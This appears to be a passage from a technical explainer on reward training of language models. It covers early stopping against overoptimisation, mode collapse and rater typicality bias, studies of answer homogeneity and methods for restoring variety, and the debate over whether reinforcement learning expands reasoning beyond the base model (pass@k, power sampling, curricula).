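Stopping early takes little effort and works with any reward, but the developer has to know when quality peaks. The training score can't show this because it keeps rising, and the peak can come at step 130 in one run and after step 400 in another. Stopping the judge's own training early can also help. Raychev and colleagues found that a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy on fixed pairs trained a better writer than the same judge did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%. They identified the best stopping points afterwards,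 using the reference judge's ratings. A developer would need a similar judge or human raters to get such ratings in advance.

Human ratings are most informative when people read the outputs that the optimisation selects. In the opening example, a person who read 20 ordinary outputs would have an 82% chance of seeing no flawed ones. If the same person read 20 outputs that had each won a best-of-64 selection, they would typically find nine or ten flawed ones.

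## Does training for preferred outputs make them all alike?

Reward training can also cause mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same output again and again. Unlike overoptimisation, which happens when the measure of quality is wrong, mode collapse can happen even when every score is right.

### A reward scores one output at a time

Suppose a model generates four coffee jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. People find them equally funny, and each has a reward of 6. The mean reward is 6 whether the model alternates between the jokes or always generates the first one. Because the reward depends on one output at a time, it can't favour variety. Any variety that remains after training depends on the starting model and the KL penalty.

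GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out how much that is. Dividing the optimal policy's probability for one output by its probability for another gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{q(y_1\mid x)}{q(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the first joke stays four times as common as the last joke, however weak the penalty. Training on equal rewards therefore doesn't make a rare good answer more likely relative to a common one. When the rewards differ even slightly, a weak penalty turns that difference into a large difference in probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.001, which the researchers describe as common, the better-scoring output becomes about $2.7\times10^{43}$ times as likely as one that was equally common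 before training.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could give, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Both calculations are correct, because the probability of an answer can be above zero but so small, such as $10^{-43}$, that the answer will never appear in practice.

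GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Across several penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because equal rewards should have preserved the original proportions. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generators, describes a likely reason. Training uses samples from the current policy, so once the policy stops producing some kind of output, neither the reward nor the penalty can bring it back. A chance surplus of one number early in training may therefore grow until the other disappears.

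### Raters prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the ratings as well as the objective. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, a reward model learns a mixture of real quality and familiarity:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log q(y\mid x)$$

Here $q$ is the base model, whose probabilities measure how typical a text is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of this typicality bias.

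To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, though, so some of this preference may be deserved. The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text.

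Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\; q(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent on $q$ is now greater than 1. This is sharpening, and among equally good answers it has the same effect as lowering the temperature for whole texts. In the joke example, let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Raters then prefer the most common joke to the rarest one only 53% of the time, but training magnifies that preference:

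| $\beta$ | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Chance that two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 49% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 15% | 1% | 0.02% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0.05% | under 0.001% | 92% |

The bias matters most where many answers are about equally good, as in jokes and stories. If one answer is much better than the rest, its true reward can outweigh the bias.

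### A score that has to please everyone

Reward models usually learn from many people's choices pooled together. Suppose that a third of readers like comic stories best, a third lyrical ones and a third dark ones, and that everyone's second choice is a plain, pleasant story. The plain story then beats each of the others two to one, although it is nobody's favourite. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is $\ln 2$ higher than theirs. If the starting model writes all four kinds equally often, training with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of the plain story by $2^{10}$, so it makes up 99.7% of the output.

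In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert gives pooled preferences as one reason why chatbots write dull prose. Readers disagree about what good writing is, and developers optimise for an average user, which suppresses quirks. His other reasons have less to do with pooling. Style competes with many other training goals and is hard to measure. Rich prose takes longer to read, and raters paid by the item have a reason to hurry. Developers also train models to stay neutral, whereas the best writing often expresses a clear opinion. Lambert thinks a model with a strong voice is possible, but no developer will give up performance in mathematics or code to make one.

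This argument rests on experience in training models, not on an experiment. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide some supporting evidence in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar quality overall.

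### How alike are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for measuring how similar models' answers are. The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model at temperature 1. They scored the similarity of each pair of answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A score of 1 meant the answers were essentially identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

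That study compared its scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two answers about coffee will resemble each other more than an answer about coffee resembles one about tax. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but the study had no human answers to show how much similarity is normal.

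The critics also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which 25 models' metaphors about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. In the answers from 43 models that the original researchers supplied, 90.2% used a river. The answers were therefore concentrated on one image rather than split into two clusters. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics the critics tried, so this example makes models' answers look more alike than they usually are.

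Later studies added a comparison with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models with human volunteers on 390 prompts in 13 languages. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and counting exact matches. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers to that prompt, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an older psychology study.

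| Study | What it compares | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davey and colleagues | Similarity of one model's repeated answers, against different people's | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| Davey and colleagues | Similarity of different models' answers, against different people's | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Parikh | Average share of the most common word, 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Parikh | The same with one vote per model, 14 categories | 75% | 34% |

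The gap between 0.857 and 0.657 comes from comparing one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend this comparison on the grounds that many users consult the same model, but 0.750 is the fairer figure for whether different models give similar answers. The result doesn't depend on embeddings, since the models' answers also shared more short strings of letters than people's did, even when the researchers cut all answers to the same maximum length.

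Basque was the only language in which different models' answers varied more than different people's, although a single model's repeated answers were still more alike than people's. Some of this variety came from the smallest models, which often produced incoherent text in Basque. The gap in variety between models and people was larger in languages where the models were more competent.

Both human comparisons have limits. Davey and colleagues had only about three human answers per prompt. Parikh's human data came from US undergraduates around 2004, who were listing as many examples as they could. The students also had a default answer when asked for a country, with 66% naming the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers. Still, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories, and the two studies used such different methods that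 a shared flaw is unlikely to explain both results.

### Is preference training to blame?

These comparisons don't show which stage of training causes the sameness. Parikh therefore tested open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage. For OLMo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models was:

| Stage | Share |
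|---|---|
| Base model | 23% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 54% |
| After DPO | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% |

Most of the change came before any training on preferences, and part of it is the model learning to answer questions. But the base models already favored the common answers. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six popular answers in each category, they gave the most common one the highest probability in 56–68% of categories, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Fine-tuning made the OLMo model give that answer more consistently.

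Preference training can also weaken a tendency that an earlier stage introduced. When asked to pick any word, the 105 models most commonly gave "serendipity", in 46% of responses. The OLMo base model never gave it in 199 attempts. The rate rose to 14% after fine-tuning, then fell to 7% and 2% over the two later stages.

One-word answers can't show whether stories have become alike in plot or tone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which some models lost the most variety during fine-tuning and others during DPO. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. Preference training is one cause of sameness, and its importance depends on the model and the task.

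### Training on the human spread of answers

Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, as in the last column of the joke table. They divided each model's chance by the chance for people, so a ratio above 1 means too much repetition and a ratio below 1 means too much variety. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of their four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the programs' structures were, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than people.

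They then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With enough examples, the survey ratios came close to 1 for all four models. The programming ratios also moved towards 1, from above and from below. This is what the training objective should produce. If $C(p)$ is the chance that two human answers match and $C(q)$ is the model's, then

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\;\le\;\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof compares the chance that two independent answers match under the model's distribution and under the human one. These chances can't differ by more than the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. Because the answers are independent, that divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the limit is the square root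 of the single-answer divergence. If training brings the single-answer divergence down to 0.01 nats, the model's chance of a match is within 10 percentage points of the human one.

For simulating survey respondents, this is exactly what a developer wants. For writing, it restores typical human quality along with typical human variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt and needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A model that always picks its most likely output will answer a request for one joke with its most likely joke, but its most likely list of five will contain five different jokes.

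*Verbalized Sampling* compares this with an ordinary request and with a plain request for five answers. Diversity scores run from 0 to 100, and human ratings of pairs run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Measure | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | Diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Poems | Human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
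| Stories | Diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Stories | Human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | Diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Jokes | Human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain. For stories, people noticed a difference only when the request mentioned probabilities. An AI judge rated answers in lists slightly lower in quality, but the drop was smaller for larger models.

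*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking a model for probabilities along with its answers had no consistent advantage over asking only for all the answers. On questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's lists of up to 100 answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Asking for several answers clearly helps, but the benefit of adding probabilities depends on the task.

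Asking for something unusual works less well. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Banning overused answers has a similar weakness. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied names such as Elara and Elias, which appear far more often in AI stories than in human ones. When they banned the usual names, the models began overusing other names, and fewer than half as many were names that real people have.

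Each request starts afresh, so a model has no record of the names it used in earlier stories. One method has the model write each story with blanks for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. A program chooses among the sets, favouring names it has rarely used before. Across 20 models, this cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The names stayed about as natural, but the method does nothing about repeated plots.

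### Rewards that depend on the other outputs

Developers can also change the reward so that repetition lowers it. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and give every answer above it the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{q(z)}{q(y)}$$

where $z$ is the most common of the good answers. The second term is a bonus for rarity. For the fourth joke it is $\beta\ln 4$, which makes the joke four times as likely and exactly cancels its disadvantage, so all four jokes end up at 25%. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often.

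On creative requests, the results were less clear. The best version gave 4.6 distinct kinds of answer on average, compared with 4.0 for both the original model and GRPO. It also scored higher with a reward model not used in training. But on an embedding-based measure of variety, it did no better than GRPO and worse than the original model. The bonus rewards rare texts, and a rare text may be an unusual wording of a common idea. The method also ignores differences in quality above the threshold.

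*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the result, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the three-answer example, with scores of 9, 5 and 2, the excellent answer would have a probability of 56%, the ordinary one 31% and the poor one 13%. The answers would stay varied, but they would still include the poor one.

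*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, a training method for image models that gives each picture extra reward for differing from others made for the same prompt. DRIFT also adds random noise to the prompt during training and leaves out pictures with unusual rewards. At equal scores on the main reward, its pictures were 4–81% more varied than those from competing methods, depending on the comparison. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists similar ideas for text, including DivPO, which selects good but rare answers as the preferred ones.

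These methods encourage difference for its own sake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, instead used human examples to determine how much variety is right. They trained a story writer together with a discriminator, a second model that estimates the probability that a person wrote a given story. The writer earned a reward only if an AI judge preferred its story to a human one, and the size of the reward was the discriminator's estimate. An ideal discriminator's estimate for a story with features $z$ is

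$$D(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

where $\rho(z)$ is how common those features are in human stories and $\pi(z)$ is how common they are in the model's. Suppose that 10% of human stories are ominous and half of the model's are. If tone is the only feature, a winning ominous story earns 0.17, while a winning story in another tone earns 0.64. The more often the model repeats itself, the less it earns.

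The ominous stories come from a real experiment. When the researchers rewarded the model only for the AI judge's preference, more than half of its stories became ominous, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% of the model's stories were overwritten. With the discriminator, the stories stayed varied and much closer to the human mix. A different AI judge preferred them to human stories 22% of the time, up from 2% before training, and training on the judge's preference alone raised that rate only slightly more. KL penalties preserved variety less well than the discriminator, and the strongest penalty also limited the improvement in quality.

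The discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories instead, it relied mostly on their length, and training became unstable. The human stories still won 78% of the comparisons, so the method improves the tradeoff between quality and variety but doesn't produce excellent fiction.

### When is one good answer enough?

When someone asks for the capital of France, variety in the answers would only add errors. Variety matters little even for a joke if one person asks once. The lack of it becomes a problem when thousands of people ask for a story and all get the same one, though none of them can tell this from their own copy.

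Variety also matters when someone will choose among the outputs. In the example with comic, lyrical and dark stories, a model that offers one of each gives every reader their favourite kind, while a model that offers four plain stories gives everyone their second choice. Best-of-N also needs outputs that differ.

Varied outputs can indirectly help even with tasks that have a single right answer. In *Verbalized Sampling*, researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 1,000 competition mathematics problems written by GPT-4.1. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests before this training. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered its average to 26.1%, while problems requested in lists of five raised it to 30.5%, and problems requested in lists with probabilities raised it to 32.7%.

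## Can reward training take a model beyond what its data contained?

Training on problems with checkable answers has made language models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from. Some think reward training only makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Others think reward training can produce abilities the model didn't have before.

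Under the formula for the optimal policy, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model gives every text some probability, however small, so the formula doesn't rule out any text. In principle, a base model can already write a valid proof of any theorem with a short enough proof, and so can a program that picks tokens at random. The dispute is about what a model can do in a practical number of attempts.

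### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model's score on a test is the average of its scores on the individual problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all, given many attempts.

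Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reward training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts | Base model, first problem | Base model, second problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 50% |
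| 64 | 100% | 73% | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far ahead with one attempt but falls behind with seven or more. Training made a frequent success nearly certain but eliminated a rare one. If training had taught the model to solve new kinds of problems without losing old ones, the model would stay ahead at large $k$ too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the curves crossed this way in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its reinforcement-trained version at 128 attempts. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

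Lucky guesses become a problem at large $k$. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. For 25 grade-school problems, the base model had reached the right answer in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. The same was true for five out of six AIME problems. Luck explains even fewer of the successes in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

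Later experiments support these findings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) collected 29 grade-school problems that a small base model got wrong with greedy decoding but right after reward training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random attempts at each. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using GRPO, the method without a critic. On 500 competition problems, pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, while pass@256 fell from 96.2% to 93.0%.

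### Gains that the average hides

Chen and colleagues argue that a model can gain new abilities even when its pass@256 falls. During training, their model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The average shows only the net change.

Some of the new successes may be luck. If a model's ability hasn't changed and it succeeds once in 512 attempts, that success is as likely to fall in the first 256 as in the last. Going from no successes to one on a problem is therefore weak evidence of improvement. If there are five successes, the probability that all of them fall in the last 256 attempts by chance is about 3%.

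The losses come from training on problems the model can already solve. GRPO often uses only eight attempts per problem. A problem the model solves even once in eight attempts is probably almost certain to be solved in 256, so further training on it can't add much to pass@256 but can still concentrate the policy on its most common solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

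When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Wrong answers had a reward of −1, so training made the sampled mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers, including correct solutions that hadn't yet appeared.

Sampling settings also affect which problems a model appears unable to solve. Both studies used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. If a solution depends on a token just outside that threshold, the base model will fail however often it tries. Training that slightly raises the token's probability can then appear to have created a new ability.

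### Power sampling

If reward training only concentrates probability on solutions the base model already favours, a program might achieve the same result without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which draws whole texts from the distribution

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. They used $\alpha=4$. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the exact relation between this whole-text sharpening and a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time:

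$$p_\alpha(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha}\;\zeta(y_t),\qquad \zeta(y_t)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x,y_{\le t})^{\alpha}$$

The sum runs over every possible completion $c$. The first factor alone would give ordinary sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$. The second factor, $\zeta$, is large when a token leads to a few very likely completions and small when the probability is spread over many. In the earlier example with two equally likely openings, A's completions had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 given that opening, and B's had 0.5 each. With $\alpha=2$, $\zeta$ is 0.68 for A and 0.5 for B, which gives A its 58%. Like a value function, $\zeta$ depends on how the text could continue, but it measures likelihood instead of quality.

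No program can add up all the completions of a long text. Karan and Du instead used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two texts at a time:

1. The model writes the next 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest.
3. The program computes the acceptance probability for replacing the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$:

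$$A=\min\left(1,\;\frac{p(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}{p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{g(y\mid y')}{g(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

4. It switches to the new text with probability $A$ and otherwise keeps the old one.
5. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens, and the process continues until the text is complete.

Here $g(y'\mid y)$ is the probability that step 2 turns $y$ into $y'$. The first ratio favours more likely texts, and the second corrects for the model proposing some texts more often than others. With enough rewrites, the results follow the power distribution. In these experiments, the procedure generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

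Karan and Du compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and did better in programming, although GRPO training used only mathematics. Unlike GRPO, it also kept the base model's success rate at large $k$. But lowering the temperature alone produced more than three quarters of power sampling's gain in mathematics. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO was 59.8 points, in programming with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, partly because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

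### Is the power distribution a good target?

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that samplers run for a practical number of steps behave like a search that keeps the most likely draft it finds, and don't reach the power distribution. Simple forms of best-of-N that scored drafts by the base model's own probabilities reproduced most of the gains of one such sampler.

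The same researchers then trained models to match the power distribution directly, using a reward of $r=\beta(\alpha-1)\log q$, which turns the formula for the optimal policy into $q^{\alpha}$. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, accuracy rose from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling to 78.4% in mathematics, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on science questions. Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points in mathematics and nothing in science. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, which tend to be more probable because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. The imperfect samplers did not have this problem because they never got close to the power distribution.

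In *Reasoning with Sampling* (the same main title as Karan and Du's paper), Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) improved the sampler instead. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, so rewriting from there changes details and keeps the overall approach. Their method more often rewrites from positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, such as the point where a proof commits to induction or contradiction. They report better results than reward-trained models and, in most settings, than best-of-N with about the same number of tokens. Talwar and colleagues didn't test this sampler, but if matching the power distribution accurately makes a base model's answers uselessly short, a sampler that came close enough to that distribution should have the same problem.

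### Decisions the base model would not make

Power sampling favors outputs that the base model already makes probable, whereas reward training can favor ones it rarely produces. In the three-answer example, sharpening removed the excellent answer, while reward training made it the most common.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in a model with 4 billion parameters. Reward training had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling did not consistently raise accuracy on these problems, though it added two to four points on an easier test. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token.

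| Who chooses the tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's first choice wherever the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's first choice wherever they differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model begins its solutions with "Alright", and borrowing that word alone recovered 35%. But 4% of a solution is about 250 tokens, and every early choice affects what the base model writes afterwards. The resulting solutions were nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

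In successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the trained model's substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. Others led to a check. In one case, the base model was about to move on after adding up a total, but the trained model wrote "Wait" and then looked for double counting. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the word helps only where there is something to check.

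With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the system found reasoning the base model could never produce. The trained model's most likely token may have been the base model's second most likely. But their results show that reward training does more than sharpen the base model's probabilities, because always picking the base model's most likely token at the same places recovered much less of the gain.

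### Reaching solutions that never appear

GRPO can't reinforce a solution the model never writes. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the group's average, and every attempt gets a credit of zero.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model could barely solve and ten that it had failed in all 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to these problems, then continued training it with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points from the starting models' average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Since the teacher's solutions were new data, this result doesn't show what a reward can do alone.

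Easier problems can take the teacher's place. Suppose that a solution needs ten steps and that the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. The whole solution then has a probability of $10^{-20}$, and no affordable number of attempts would find it. But suppose that other training problems need only one of these steps. Eight attempts at such a problem include a success about 8% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If each round of training doubles the odds of the right step, and the improvement carries over to the long problem, the chances change as follows:

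| Rounds | Chance of one right step | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $10^{-20}$ |
| 5 | 24% | about 1 in 1.3 million |
| 7 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 40% |

By the formula for the optimal policy, a reward of 1 for success and a $\beta$ of 1.44 double the odds of success in each round, if drift is measured from the previous round's policy. No round changes any single step much, but the whole solution ends up $4\times10^{19}$ times as likely. The image generator that learned to draw a dolphin riding a bike, and whose training also included easier prompts, may have improved in a similar way.

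### Building shortcuts from single steps

The best evidence from 2026 that reward training alone can take a model beyond its data comes from an artificial task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a network from scratch on invented rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what its data contained. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another might turn "bc" into "a". The training data contained only sequences in which each step applied one rule once.

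In the reward training, the network received a long string and had 256 tokens to reduce it to the one symbol that had generated it. At the harder levels, the ordinary step-by-step solution was too long to fit. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol. Before reward training, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the network solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest level, 6% at the third and none at the fourth and fifth. After reward training on the first three levels, it could solve problems at the fourth and fifth within 16 attempts.

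It did this by combining steps. With the two rules above, "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The trained network learned to replace "bae" with "a" directly, which no training example had shown, and it reused such shortcuts in other problems. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps after about 12,500.

Repeated fine-tuning on the network's own successful attempts improved it faster at first, then levelled off. This method copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid shortcuts that happened to do no harm. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it makes a shortcut less likely if that shortcut appears more often in the failures.

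The network had already learned every rule it needed, but its usual solutions were too long for the token limit. Training led it to combine familiar steps into shorter solutions. These shortcuts were new, and with them the network succeeded within 16 attempts where it had previously failed 1,024 times, though someone who holds the first view could call this efficiency. In a more realistic test, the language model Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits that it had rarely managed to simplify in 1,024 attempts. Its shortcuts also worked on a pattern that training had never required.

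The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues trained for only 140 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a trained model from step 460. Steps in different experiments aren't directly comparable, but a study that stops early could miss shortcuts that take thousands of iterations to form. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

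### Proofs of open conjectures

In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. Nobody had written those proofs before, so no training data contained them. A model's output can therefore surpass everything in its data.

We can't tell from the proofs how much reward training contributed. A model may combine techniques that different mathematicians knew, much as the model trained on invented facts sometimes answered questions that no single expert could. Much of the success may also come from search. A program that checks proofs is a nearly perfect reward, so drawing more attempts doesn't lead to overoptimisation. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt, 100,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, even without reward training.

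To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools, human guidance and number of attempts as the trained model. If the base model also found the proof, reward training would have saved computation without being essential. A published proof doesn't need this comparison, because it only has to convince mathematicians that the theorem is true.
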